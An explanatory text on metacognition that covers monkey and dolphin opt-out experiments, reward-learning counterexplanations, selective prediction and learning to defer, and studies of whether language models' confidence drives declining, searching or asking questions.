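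Failing to report a change is also weak evidence of not having noticed it, because people may notice it and then forget. Spehn and Reder reply that such brief awareness would hardly count as awareness. Still, people who are aware of a change do seem to adapt better. When students solved a long series of puzzles in which the more successful of two strategies changed partway through, those who noticed the change as it happened shifted their choices most, while those who never noticed it also shifted, but less.

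## Animals and toddlers that decline tests or seek help

Monkeys and children who have barely begun to talk can't rate their confidence on a scale, so researchers have to judge whether they monitor their own memory from what they do, such as skipping a hard test or turning to someone for help. Experiments on animals therefore rely on control, even when the researchers think that monitoring alone would count as metacognition. A monkey that knew it had forgotten something but had no way to act on this, like Nelson and Narens's spy, would behave exactly like a monkey that knew nothing about its own memory.

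In *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans* (2009), the psychologist Robert Hampton lists four requirements for an experiment on metacognition in animals. The animal must do a task that researchers can score, and it must do better on some trials than on others. It must also show a second behaviour that could reflect how well it is doing, such as skipping a trial, and the researchers must check whether this behaviour correlates with its performance.

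The second behaviour can be something other than a decision, such as where a child looks. Proust (2019), in *From Comparative Studies to Interdisciplinary Research on Metacognition*, describes an experiment by Paulus and colleagues in which three-and-a-half-year-olds learned pairs of animals and objects and then rated their confidence in each answer on a row of five smileys. Their ratings were no higher for the pairs they remembered, but they looked longer at the confident smileys when they had answered correctly. So researchers can sometimes detect a signal that a child isn't using to regulate anything, though in studies of monkeys they have mostly looked for choices.

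### Choosing before the test appears

Hampton's own experiment, from 2001, used two male rhesus monkeys. Each trial had four steps.

1. A picture appears on a touchscreen, and the monkey studies it.
2. The picture disappears for long enough that the monkey often forgets it. During training, Hampton lengthened this delay until the monkeys' scores fell between chance and perfection.
3. Two symbols appear. Touching one leads to a memory test. Touching the other gives the monkey a food that it likes less but is certain to get. On a third of the trials only the test symbol appears, so the monkey has to take the test.
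4. In the test, the monkey sees four pictures and has to touch the one from the start of the trial. If it is right, it gets its preferred food.

A monkey that values the guaranteed food half as much as the preferred food should take the test only when its chance of being right is above 50%. If it has forgotten the picture, its chance is 25%, so it should decline.

Comparing forced tests with chosen ones shows whether the monkey declines when it has forgotten. Suppose it remembers the picture on 60% of trials and guesses among four pictures on the rest. On forced tests it will get 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 70% right. On the tests it chooses, it will also get 70% right if it declines at random, but 100% if it declines whenever it has forgotten. Hampton's monkeys did better on the tests they chose than on the ones they had to take.

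Hampton then changed how much the monkeys could remember. On some trials no picture appeared at the start, and the monkeys declined most of these tests. When he varied the delay before the test, the monkeys almost always took it after 15 to 30 seconds. After two to four minutes they made many more errors on the tests they took, one monkey declined whenever it could, and the other became much more likely to decline. The delay results are weaker evidence than they seem, because a monkey could notice a long wait without consulting its memory. Comparing chosen with forced tests at the same delay avoids this problem.

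### Bets, hints and help

A monkey that declines a test does not learn the answer by doing so. In other experiments, animals and children could try to find out what they didn't know, which is closer to process regulation.

Nate Kornell, Lisa Son and Herbert Terrace (2007) gave rhesus monkeys both kinds of task. In the betting task, which *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?* also describes, a monkey saw six pictures and then nine, and had to touch the one that had been among the six. Before finding out whether it was right, it touched a high-confidence or low-confidence icon. A high bet earned a large reward only if the answer was right, while a low bet earned a small reward either way. The monkeys bet high more often after right answers than after wrong ones. They had learned to bet in perceptual tasks and carried the skill over to this memory task.

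In the hint task, the monkeys had to learn by trial and error to touch a set of photographs in the right order. They could ask for a hint, which showed them the next photograph, and asked less often as they learned the order. But the photographs were also becoming familiar, so the monkeys may have been responding to how new the photographs looked.

Josep Call and Malinda Carpenter (2001) hid food in one of several opaque tubes. Subjects sometimes saw which tube it went into and sometimes didn't, but they could always bend down and look through the tubes before choosing. Children, chimpanzees and orangutans looked more often when they hadn't seen the food being hidden, and rhesus monkeys did the same in later research.

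Louise Goupil and colleagues (2016) ran a similar test on 20-month-olds. Each child watched an adult hide a toy, waited, and then pointed to where she thought it was. Some children could ask a parent for help, while the others had to decide alone. Those who could ask made fewer errors, and they asked mainly when the choice was difficult. This is good but not conclusive evidence that they were regulating their behaviour by what they remembered. A child who doesn't know where to point might look at her parent simply because she isn't busy pointing, and she has probably learned at home that hesitating brings help.

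### How reward history can look like doubt

The first study to report metacognition in an animal, by J. David Smith and colleagues in 1995, tested a bottlenose dolphin. The dolphin learned to press one paddle for a tone of 2,100 Hz and another for any lower tone, down to 1,200 Hz. The researchers then added a third paddle that let it skip the trial and get an easy tone instead. It rarely pressed this paddle for low tones, but pressed it more often as the tones approached 2,100 Hz, where it made most of its mistakes.

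The dolphin may have been unsure about those tones, but it may also have learned that answering them was unrewarding. Mike Le Pelley (2012) simulated simple reward learners and found that they could account for the animals' response patterns as well as a metacognitive strategy could. The psychologists John Staddon and Jérémie Jozefowiez, with colleagues, had made similar arguments.

A minimal learner of this kind stores a value *V* for each response to each tone. After each response it moves *V* a little towards the reward *r* that followed:

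*V* ← *V* + α(*r* − *V*),

where α is a small number that sets the speed of learning. Over many trials, *V* settles near the average reward. Suppose that a right answer is worth +1, a wrong answer brings a time-out worth −1, and declining is worth 0.3. The value of answering is then *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1, where *p* is the proportion of right answers for that tone. These are illustrative figures.

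| Tone | Right answers | Learned value of answering | Value of declining | The learner's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 Hz | 99% | 0.98 | 0.3 | Answers |
| 1,900 Hz | 85% | 0.70 | 0.3 | Answers |
| 2,085 Hz | 55% | 0.10 | 0.3 | Declines |

The learner declines whenever *p* is below 0.65, as if it had a confidence threshold of 65%. But it has only learned what each response to each tone is worth, and never estimates *p* or assesses its own hearing. Time-outs can produce the same pattern even if declining earns nothing. If a time-out is worth −2, answering the 2,085 Hz tone is worth 0.55 − 0.90 = −0.35, so the learner does better by declining.

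Comparing chosen with forced trials on the same tone doesn't fully answer this objection. A 2,090 Hz tone may sound slightly different to the dolphin each time. When it sounds like 2,060 Hz, the dolphin answers correctly. When it sounds like 2,095 Hz, the dolphin declines, because answering tones that sound like that has been poorly rewarded. It would often have been wrong on those trials, so it will be more accurate on chosen trials than on forced ones. What the dolphin hears predicts its success better than the tone itself does, which meets the test for an informative signal, but the dolphin may have learned only which sounds lead to rewards.

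Hampton adds two rival explanations that don't depend on the stimulus. The first is that an animal that doesn't know the answer tends to hesitate and could learn to decline whenever it does, just as an onlooker could use the hesitation to predict its errors. The second is *response competition*, in which an animal with no strong urge to pick any particular answer is more likely to do whatever else is available, such as pressing the third paddle or looking down a tube.

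### What later experiments rule out

Researchers have tried to exclude these explanations with new designs, one of which delays feedback. Smith and colleagues, and later Couchman and colleagues, gave monkeys the rewards and time-outs for several trials together, so that an animal could not easily tell which trial had earned what. Suppose the simple learner gets its feedback after every four trials and credits each tone with the average. If the 2,085 Hz tone appears with three tones like the 1,900 Hz one, answering it will seem worth (0.10 + 3 × 0.70)/4 = 0.55. That is more than declining is worth, so the learner should stop declining. But at least some monkeys kept declining the difficult trials. Delayed feedback does less to rule out habits that an animal formed in earlier training with immediate feedback.

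Another design changes the stimuli. Hampton suggests testing the dolphin on tones around 3,100 Hz. A reward learner would have no stored values for these and would need to learn again which ones to avoid, whereas an animal that responds to its own uncertainty should decline the difficult ones immediately. Kornell, Son and Terrace's monkeys passed a test of this kind when they switched from perceptual judgments to a memory task. Templer and Hampton (2011), in *Rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta) show robust evidence for memory awareness*, trained six monkeys to decline memory tests and found that the behaviour transferred to two tests that weakened memory and one that improved it. But hesitation goes with errors in almost any task, so a monkey that had learned to decline after hesitating would also pass. In her 2015 thesis, *Rhesus monkeys generalize metacognitive responding across perceptual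 and memory tasks*, Emily Brown found similar transfer and called the evidence that monkeys use a general signal such as uncertainty "provisional".

In the third design, which Hampton used in 2001, the animal chooses whether to take the test before seeing it. Its choice therefore can't depend on hesitation over the test pictures or on competition between answering and declining. The animal could still rely on some general state, such as how alert it feels. But the monkeys also declined when they had been shown no picture to remember, so this explanation works only if seeing a picture makes them alert.

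Hampton's 2009 review assesses how well several experiments rule out the three rival explanations. In one of them, from 1998, monkeys saw four random shapes and then had to indicate whether a test shape had been among them. They remembered the middle two less well and declined more tests on them. The test shape's appearance gave no clue to which position it had held.

| Experiment | Cues in the stimulus | The animal's own hesitation | Response competition |
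|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphin and tones | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Monkeys and lists of four shapes | Ruled out | Possible | Possible |
| Monkeys looking down tubes | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possible |
| Monkeys betting after answering | Ruled out | Possible | Ruled out |
| Monkeys choosing before the test | Ruled out | Unlikely | Ruled out |

Later evidence has filled some of the gaps. Subias, Katsu and Yamada (2024), in *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, report that apes and macaques didn't look down the tubes less when the reward was better. If apes looked only because they had no strong urge to choose, a better reward should have strengthened that urge and made them look less. Apes instead looked more, even when they already knew where the reward was, although they may just enjoy looking at good food. When researchers made looking harder, apes cut down on it mainly when they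 already knew the answer.

Other experiments interfere with the brain. David Washburn and colleagues used magnetic pulses to disrupt a monkey's memory, and it still declined tests appropriately. This is strong evidence that the monkey wasn't relying on external cues, but it comes from one animal. When Miyamoto and colleagues temporarily deactivated parts of monkeys' frontal cortex, the monkeys remembered as well as before but judged their memories less accurately. Cai and colleagues found in a similar experiment that monkeys relied on their own response times only when a frontal area was disrupted, which suggests that they normally use something better than hesitation. These results matter more than another demonstration of selective declining because they show that a memory and the judgment about it can change separately.

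### The present state of the debate

Most researchers now accept that great apes and some macaques can monitor and control some of their own cognitive processes, according to Subias and colleagues. They also report agreement that simple associative learning can't fully explain the results, though they think no single method excludes every other explanation. In *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events* (Templer, Brown and Hampton, 2018), monkeys saw five images and had to choose which of two had come first. They were less accurate, and more likely to avoid the test, when the two images had appeared close together. In *Prospective and concurrent metamemory of familiarity and working memory by rhesus monkeys* (2025), six monkeys judged their memory accurately both before and during the test. But Hampton (2019) reports that monkeys' choices improve their accuracy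 more when the test is already in view.

Some results are negative. In *Monkey Judgments of Memory* (2025), Beran and Friedlein found that most of their monkeys made the same wager whatever the type of trial. Pigeons have not reliably passed tests like Hampton's. Capuchin monkeys learned to press an "intermediate" key for displays of medium density, but rarely used an "uncertain" key, even when errors brought penalties. This helps the case for macaques, which do use an "uncertain" key, because it suggests that they aren't just treating it as a key for the middle of the range. The result is harder to interpret for capuchins, because they tolerate risk well and may answer even when unsure.

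Monkeys also use external cues. In an experiment by Ferrigno and colleagues, they bet more on their memory for high-contrast pictures, although they remembered these no better. People make similar mistakes, so Subias and colleagues question whether relying on an external cue should automatically rule out metacognition in an animal. It shouldn't if the animal's behaviour also depends on something else. It is fair to hold monkeys to the same standard as the Haifa students, whose judgments of learning carried information about their own memories even though the students probably used the look of the words too.

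It also matters little whether the animal learned to decline through reward. Hampton points out that an animal could associate declining with a weak memory just as it associates a response with a light. Proust similarly argues that animals and people use internal feedback, such as how easily an answer comes, to learn which cues tend to precede success. Le Pelley's learner and a monkey that monitors its memory might therefore follow the same update rule, with the first storing values for tones and the second for the state of its own memory. They differ in the cue they use, which researchers can identify only by holding the stimulus constant while the memory varies, or the reverse.

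An animal can raise its accuracy and earn more food by opting out of tests without using metacognition. Opting out counts as metacognition only if the choice depends on a signal about the animal's own processing, not only on the stimulus. Hampton's 2001 monkeys probably meet this condition, whether or not meeting it requires thoughts about one's own mind, as some philosophers hold. The dolphin may meet it too, but its choices of paddle can't show that. Similarly, a language model's refusal to answer questions that look hard can't show that it has assessed its own answers.

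## Selective prediction and deferral: declining to answer below a threshold

Engineers often build software that can decline to answer, just as Hampton's monkeys could choose a symbol to skip the test. Suppose the company with the 10,000 emails has trained its classifier. Misfiling a complaint is expensive, so the engineers let the classifier file an email only when its confidence is high, and they send the rest to a clerk. Computer scientists call this *selective prediction*. It needs a predictor, which produces an answer for every input, and a rule that accepts or rejects each answer.

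In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) measure such a system by its *coverage*, the share of inputs it answers, and its *selective risk*, the error rate on those inputs. If the classifier files 800 of 1,000 emails and gets 16 of them wrong, its coverage is 80% and its selective risk is 2%, however badly it would have done on the other 200. They call the ability to know what you don't know "a rudimentary kind of self-awareness".

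### Where to put the threshold

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses *L* points and no answer scores 0. If the probability of being right is *p*, answering earns *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* points on average. This is at least zero when

*p* ≥ *L*/(1 + *L*).

When an error loses 4 points, the system should answer only if it is at least 80% sure. The same formula gives a best threshold of 50% for the Haifa students when they lost one shekel for an error, 91% when they lost ten, and 75% for the Swiss children, who lost three points.

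The table applies the rule to 100 answers, 20 at each of five confidence levels, with a penalty of 4. The last three columns show the results if the system gives every answer at or above that row's level.

| Confidence | Right answers out of 20 | Average points per answer | Coverage | Error rate | Total points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 19 | +0.75 | 20% | 5% | 15 |
| 0.85 | 17 | +0.25 | 40% | 10% | 20 |
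| 0.75 | 15 | −0.25 | 60% | 15% | 15 |
| 0.65 | 13 | −0.75 | 80% | 20% | 0 |
| 0.55 | 11 | −1.25 | 100% | 25% | −25 |

A threshold of 0.8 gives the highest total, 20 points, although a stricter one would halve the error rate. If each error lost only 1 point, the system should give all 100 answers, earning 50 points. As in Koriat and Goldsmith's simulation, raising the threshold brings diminishing returns, with the four increases in the table removing 9, 7, 5 and then 3 errors.

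The rule comes from early work on machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957) weighted errors, rejections and correct readings and looked for the rule with the best result. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) then related the error rate to the rejection rate in general. Textbook versions usually assign a penalty of 1 to an error and *c* to a rejection, and reject when the highest probability is no more than 1 − *c*. This is the same rule with *c* = 1/(1 + *L*), so *L* = 4 gives *c* = 0.2 and a threshold of 0.8. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, the system needs to determine only which side of 0.8 the probability is on, not whether it is 0.88 or 0.96.

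The formula assumes the probabilities are right. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, applied it to ten language models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, using the confidence each model stated. With penalties of 10 or more, imposing the rule raised every model's score. GPT-5 mini went from −0.54 to −0.09 on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. But all ten scores were still below zero, the score for answering nothing. The models' stated confidence differed from their accuracy by 47 to 85 percentage points on average, so the rule accepted many answers it should have rejected.

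Engineers can correct this kind of overconfidence with *temperature scaling*, which divides a classifier's internal scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. If the classifier in the table had reported 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.92 and 0.88 for its five groups of answers, a threshold of 0.8 would accept everything and lose 25 points. Rescaling the confidence would bring the total back to 20, but no rescaling that keeps the answers in the same order can change the coverage and error columns. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) confirms in experiments that temperature scaling improves calibration but not ranking. Calibration therefore determines whether the formula puts the threshold in the right place, while resolution determines how good the trade-off between coverage and error can be.

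A classifier may also be overconfident about one class and not another. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

### Building the rule

The simplest method leaves the predictor unchanged. Most classifiers end with a *softmax* layer, which turns their scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. Engineers treat the largest number as the classifier's confidence and reject the answer if that number is below a threshold. The confidence is used only after the predictor has produced its answer. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) still describes combining a confidence function with a threshold as the usual way to build a selective classifier.

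If the engineers can't put a price on errors, they can choose a maximum error rate and find the threshold from data. Geifman and El-Yaniv take labelled examples that the classifier did not train on, sort them by confidence and search for a threshold at which the error rate on accepted examples is almost certainly below the maximum. A run of few errors could be luck, so they calculate the highest true error rate *b* that would produce so few errors with some small probability δ. With no errors in *m* accepted examples, this means solving

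(1 − *b*)^*m* = δ.

For 1,000 examples and δ = 0.001, *b* is about 0.7%. Each threshold tried in the search is another chance of a lucky result, so the method also divides δ by the number of thresholds.

They tested the method on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Their network got about 6.5% of the images wrong when it had to classify all of them. With the maximum error rate set at 1%, it classified 78.6% of the test images and got 0.9% of those wrong. The method still applies confidence only to finished answers, and it uses only the ranking, so the confidence need not be a probability. The guarantee holds only if new images come from the same source as the labelled ones.

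In a third design, the network learns which inputs to reject while it learns to predict. *SelectiveNet* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2019) illustrates this with two students preparing for an exam that covers ten topics but requires them to answer only five questions. Alice revises the five easiest topics, while Bob revises all ten. Alice should do better, because she spends no effort on questions she won't answer.

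SelectiveNet has one output for the prediction and another, between 0 and 1, for whether to accept it. The second output also sets how much each example counts in training. To stop the network from rejecting everything, training adds a penalty of 32 × (shortfall)² whenever coverage, the share of examples accepted, is below a target. If the target is 80% and the network accepts 70%, the penalty is 32 × 0.1² = 0.32. A third output, used only during training, learns to predict every example. Without it, the network would start ignoring difficult images before it had learned the basic features of any.

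On CIFAR-10, SelectiveNet misclassified 0.32% of the images it answered at 70% coverage, against 0.42% for a softmax threshold on an ordinary network. At 95% coverage the error rates were 4.16% and 4.55%. These gains are small, and Geifman and El-Yaniv trained a separate network for each level of coverage. But SelectiveNet's acceptance signal influences what the predictor learns, which a threshold on a finished network can't do. The signal works like a student's decision to give up on learning the word *quincaillerie* until training ends, after which it only filters answers.

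Developers can also train a language model to reply "I don't know", for example by collecting questions it usually gets wrong and training it to give that reply to them. The model then declines within the same computation that would otherwise have produced an answer, without a separate program comparing a number with a threshold, so the signal that leads it to decline is harder to identify. The model may have learned to detect that its own knowledge is weak, or only that questions about obscure villages tend to call for "I don't know", much as Smith's dolphin may have learned which tones went unrewarded.

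### Handing the question to someone else

Chow's rule charges the same price for every rejection. If a clerk handles the rejected emails, the price depends on how often the clerk gets that kind of email right. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, prove that a system makes the fewest errors if it hands over a case whenever the classifier is no more likely to be right than the expert. If consulting the expert costs *k*, measured in errors, it should hand over when

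*p* ≤ *e* − *k*,

where *e* is the probability that the expert is right about this case.

If the classifier is 70% sure about a sarcastic email and the clerk gets such emails right 60% of the time, the classifier should keep the email. If it is 90% sure about a contract dispute and the clerk is right about 98% of those, it should hand the email over unless the penalty for asking is more than 0.08. A fixed threshold of 0.8 would instead make it hand over the sarcastic email and keep the contract dispute.

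Mozannar and Sontag train a classifier to follow this rule by adding "defer" as an extra class. Training rewards the network for choosing the right label and also for deferring whenever the expert was right. With enough data, its output for each label approaches that label's probability divided by 1 + *e*, and its output for "defer" approaches *e*/(1 + *e*). For the sarcastic email, these are 0.7/1.6 ≈ 0.44 for the likelier label, 0.3/1.6 ≈ 0.19 for the other and 0.6/1.6 ≈ 0.38 for deferring, so the network labels the email itself.

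Researchers usually trace learning to defer to David Madras and colleagues, who proposed it in 2018. Mozannar and Sontag object that the classifier in that method doesn't adapt to the expert. Adapting matters most when the classifier is too simple to handle everything. If the clerk never makes a mistake about business customers, the classifier should specialise in private ones, even if that makes it useless on business emails. Later work extends the approach to choosing among several experts, as in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026).

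A decision to defer therefore depends on how good the alternative is, as well as on self-evaluation. If a new clerk gets 80% of sarcastic emails right, the classifier should start handing them over, even though its own chance of being right is still 70%. Similarly, a monkey in the animal experiments may take a memory test less often because the guaranteed food has improved, not because it remembers less.

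### Asking the user, or searching

A classifier that defers stops working on the case, whereas an AI assistant can ask the user a question or search the web and continue with the new information. Suppose the assistant is 60% sure what the user wants, and a right answer earns 1 point while a wrong one loses 4. Answering is worth 0.6 − 1.6 = −1, so it should decline if it can't ask. If a question would make it 95% sure, asking and then answering is worth 0.95 − 0.2 = 0.75, minus a penalty for interrupting the user. If it is already 90% sure, answering is worth 0.5 and the question adds at most 0.25.

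An assistant can't use its confidence alone to decide whether to ask the user a question, just as a student can't use a judgment of learning to tell which word she will learn soonest. If the user doesn't know the answer either, asking is useless however unsure the assistant is. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same labour in vain in search, where models keep searching for answers that nobody knows. *Asking What Matters* (2026) reports a model trained to ask questions that matter to a programming task and that users can answer. It matched GPT-5's success rate of about 37% while asking an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1.

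*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) tested three models on office tasks with missing information, running 100 sessions with each and providing a tool for questioning the user. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When GPT-5.2 and Claude asked, they were on average 43% and 50% of the way through their work, and by then they may have based much of it on a wrong guess. Newer models have replaced all three. The figures also don't show whether the models asked selectively, which would require a comparison with complete instructions. *CLEAT* (2026) makes this comparison for a model trained to clarify. The model asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions, and it decided correctly whether to ask 83.95% of the time across vague and clear ones.

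How often a model asks questions also depends on its *harness*, the software that reads its outputs and determines what it does next. *AM-Bench* (2026) tested models on 48 tasks with missing or ambiguous information and found that the same change of harness could help one model and hurt another.

In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) wrote 400 questions and let commercial AI products decide whether to search the web. Half of the questions had widely known answers, and the other half were about news from two days in November 2025, after the models' training data ended.

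| | Searched on news questions | Searched on well-known questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 92% | 1% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 90% | 1% |
| Mistral Small | 20% | 0% |

Mistral Small correctly answered 38 of the 39 questions on which it searched. Of the 152 news questions on which it didn't search, it declined to answer 90, although its search tool could probably have found the answers. It may have detected that it didn't know the answers but failed to respond by searching, or it may just decline readily.

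The two selective products may have responded to clues in the wording rather than assessed their own knowledge. More than half of the news questions contained a clue such as "2025" or "recent", but only one of the well-known questions did. GPT-5 mini searched on 98% of the news questions with a clue and 82% of those without, and Grok on 99% and 77%. Most of the selectivity remains when questions with a clue are excluded, but the two sets of questions differ in other ways. For example, a question about one day's silver price sounds like something to look up. Pathirage and Srijomkwan call the study preliminary. They ran each question only once, and GPT-5 mini never received the instruction that told the others to search sparingly.

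A better test uses questions that one model can answer and another can't. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) had four small open models attempt each question ten times without tools. They used a strict criterion, counting a tool as necessary for a model if the model failed even once. They then gave the models a calculator for 4,000 arithmetic problems.

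| | Used the calculator when it needed it | Used the calculator when it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 76% | 45% |
| Qwen3-4B | 30% | 15% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26% | 14% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25% | 31% |

Three of the models used the calculator more often when they needed it, but Llama-3.2-3B used it slightly less. On factual questions with a search tool, in 31% to 42% of cases the models searched when they didn't need to or didn't search when they did. *Search2Skill* (2026) reports that four Qwen3 models searched 27 to 36 percentage points more often on science questions that they went on to get wrong. But *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) finds no consistent relation between what models know and how often they call tools, and reports that Qwen3-8B often called no tools on the questions it was least able to answer. The studies used different tasks and tools, so they don't strictly contradict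 each other, but they give little reason to expect a model that searches well in one setting to do so in another.

### Filtering answers or changing the work

The four tests separate these methods more clearly than their shared use of a threshold suggests.

| | Informative signal | Causal use | Effect on processing | Responsiveness to stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold on a finished answer | Passes if confidence ranks the answers well | Passes by construction | Fails | Passes only if someone resets the threshold |
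| Rejection learned with the predictor | Passes if the acceptance output ranks the answers well | Passes by construction | Passes in training, fails in use | Mostly fails, since a new target calls for a new network |
| Deferral to a person | Passes, but the signal also tracks the person | Passes by construction | Changes who does the work, not how the classifier does it | Fails unless engineers retrain it |
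| Search or a question to the user | Passes in part, since models also respond to wording | Unclear from rates of searching and asking | Passes | Not tested in these studies |

Applying a threshold to a finished answer is the clearest example of output filtering. If the engineers raise the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9, the classifier performs the same calculations on every email and reaches the same answers. The only change is that more emails go to the clerk. Declining can save work if it comes before the answer, as when a student skips a question without searching her memory. But the networks in both SelectiveNet and Mozannar and Sontag's method compute the answer and the decision to withhold it together, so declining saves almost no computation.

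Search and clarification differ from declining or deferring because the results or reply become part of the text the model works from. The same comparison can trigger them, though. An engineer could use the 0.8 threshold that sends doubtful answers to the clerk to start a search instead, and the same confidence would then regulate processing. Cheng and colleagues built a similar system. They trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's internal activity whether it needed a tool, and used the prediction to force or block tool calls. On arithmetic problems that the classifier had not seen in training, the mismatch between when Qwen3-8B needed a tool and when it called one fell from 41.6% to 9.4%, although the engineers, not the model, had connected the signal to the action.

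## Do language models act on their own confidence?

A model that acted on its own confidence wouldn't need a classifier like Cheng and colleagues' to decide when to use a tool. Researchers have mostly looked for this ability by letting models decline questions, as Hampton did with monkeys. But models that decline hard questions, like the monkeys, may be responding only to how the questions look.

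*Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), cites some studies that credit language models with something like metacognition and others that find their confidence judgments far from effective. It also notes that many papers use the word for any system that reflects on its output and revises it. The narrower question here is whether a model's confidence affects whether it declines to answer, and whether it declines more readily when errors have worse consequences.

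### Four phases

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, make the strongest case that a model's confidence affects whether it declines to answer. They took 1,000 factual questions from a difficult set called SimpleQA and gave each one four possible answers. One question was who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, with the options Linus Pauling, Michael Sugeno, Kazuo Tanaka and Golden Gate. The experiment has four phases.

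1. The model picks an answer and can't decline. The researchers take its confidence from the probability it assigns to the option it picks, which they correct by temperature scaling. In a separate pass, they show the model its answer and ask for a rating on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain".
2. The model sees the same questions with a fifth option, declining. The prompt warns that some questions may have no correct answer and adds that it is better to be safe than sorry. In fact every question has a correct answer.
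3. The researchers alter the model's internal activity to make it more or less confident.
4. The prompt states a threshold between 0% and 100%, and instructs the model to decline whenever its confidence is lower.

Like the compulsory test in Koriat and Goldsmith's exam, Phase 1 measures confidence before declining is possible, so the chance to decline can't affect the measurement.

OpenAI's GPT-4o got 63.7% of the questions right in phase 1. In phase 2 it declined 56.6% of them, and it declined more often when its earlier confidence had been low. Kumaran and colleagues fitted a curve to these choices and put the point at which GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or decline at about 77% confidence. The curve is roughly

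P(decline) = 1 / (1 + exp((*C* − 0.77)/0.2)),

where *C* is the model's confidence. The switch from declining to answering is gradual. At 57% confidence, GPT-4o would decline about 73% of the time, and at 97% it would still decline about 27% of the time. The 77% comes from a fit that also includes the difficulty of the questions. The coefficients for confidence alone imply a crossing point of about 56%, so the exact figure is uncertain.

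Kumaran and colleagues checked three other explanations. GPT-4o might have declined questions because they were hard in general, because information on the subject was hard to find, or because of their topic and style. They measured difficulty by running GPT-4o 20 times on each question with the options shuffled. In a statistical model with all the predictors, confidence had about ten times as large an effect as any of the others. This is better evidence than the search rates in the previous section, where a question's wording could explain much of the behaviour. But the measures of the alternatives were crude. The measure of topic and style kept only 23% of the variation in the numbers that represented the questions, and the Wikipedia search used to measure how easily information could be found failed for 32% of the questions.

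Confidence predicted GPT-4o's decisions to decline much better than its rivals did, but still weakly. On a scale where 0 means no better than knowing how often GPT-4o declines overall and 1 means perfect prediction, confidence alone scored 0.106. Declining also did little for GPT-4o's accuracy. Of 1,000 questions, it answered 300 correctly and 134 wrongly and declined 566, so its accuracy rose from 63.7% to 69.1% of the questions it answered. If its answers would otherwise have been the same as in phase 1, declining 566 questions at random would have left accuracy about the same, while declining all 363 questions it had got wrong would have left no errors. On that assumption, GPT-4o declined about 63% of the questions it had got wrong and 53% of those it had got right, which gives a Δ of only about 0.10 on Cacioli's measure of selective withdrawal.

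The separate confidence ratings were worse than the probabilities at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. But in all four models, they helped to predict when the model would decline to answer, even after the researchers accounted for the probabilities. Similarly, the Haifa students' decisions followed their confidence even on questions where it was nearly useless as a guide to accuracy.

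### Steering the model towards confidence

In phase 3, Kumaran and colleagues went beyond correlation by trying to change the model's confidence. They used Google's Gemma 3 27B because researchers can alter its internals, which they can't do with GPT-4o. As a language model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called *activations*. In *activation steering*, researchers average these numbers over each of two contrasting sets of prompts, then add the difference between the averages to the activations while the model processes a new prompt.

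To choose the two sets, they looked at questions that Gemma had answered correctly with declining available, and calculated a margin for each:

*m* = probability of the best answer − probability of declining.

The steering vector is the difference between Gemma's average activations on 25 questions with a high margin and on 25 with a low one. Adding the vector should make Gemma more confident, and subtracting it should make Gemma less confident.

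Without steering, Gemma declined to answer about 28% of 500 other questions. It declined 66.5% when the researchers steered it as far as they could towards low confidence, and 7.0% when they steered it as far as they could towards high confidence. If the steering vector changed only confidence, this would meet the test of causal use more directly than any experiment on people, because the question, the options and the prompt all stayed the same.

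That is doubtful because the margin includes the probability of declining. In the high-margin group, Gemma gave its best answer an average probability of 64% and declining 12%. In the low-margin group, the figures were 29% and 27%. Most of the contrast is in Gemma's confidence in its answer, but declining was also more than twice as likely in the low-margin group. The vector may therefore work partly by making Gemma more or less likely to decline, without changing how confident it is in its answer.

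Kumaran and colleagues addressed this with a mediation analysis, which divides an effect among the routes it might take. They attributed 67% of steering's effect to a shift in confidence and 26% to a change in the rule that maps confidence to declining. But they measured confidence as the gap between the best answer's probability and the probability of declining. Gemma always gave its most probable option, so it declined exactly when that gap was negative. The claim that steering changed how often Gemma declined by changing the gap is therefore close to true by definition.

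Other evidence suggests that Gemma does represent its confidence separately. In phase 1, when declining wasn't an option, Gemma's activations just before it answered predicted both measures of confidence. They explained 58% of the variation in the confidence taken from its probabilities and 39% of the variation in its ratings. Activations from before Gemma had seen the options were almost useless for predicting either measure. But these results don't show that Gemma uses the signal. A cleaner experiment would build the vector from phase 1 activations and test whether it changed how often Gemma declined in phase 2. Kumaran and colleagues took their vector from phase 2 because researchers usually derive a steering vector in the setting where they will apply it. That probably makes steering more effective, but it also mixes confidence with the choice of whether to decline.

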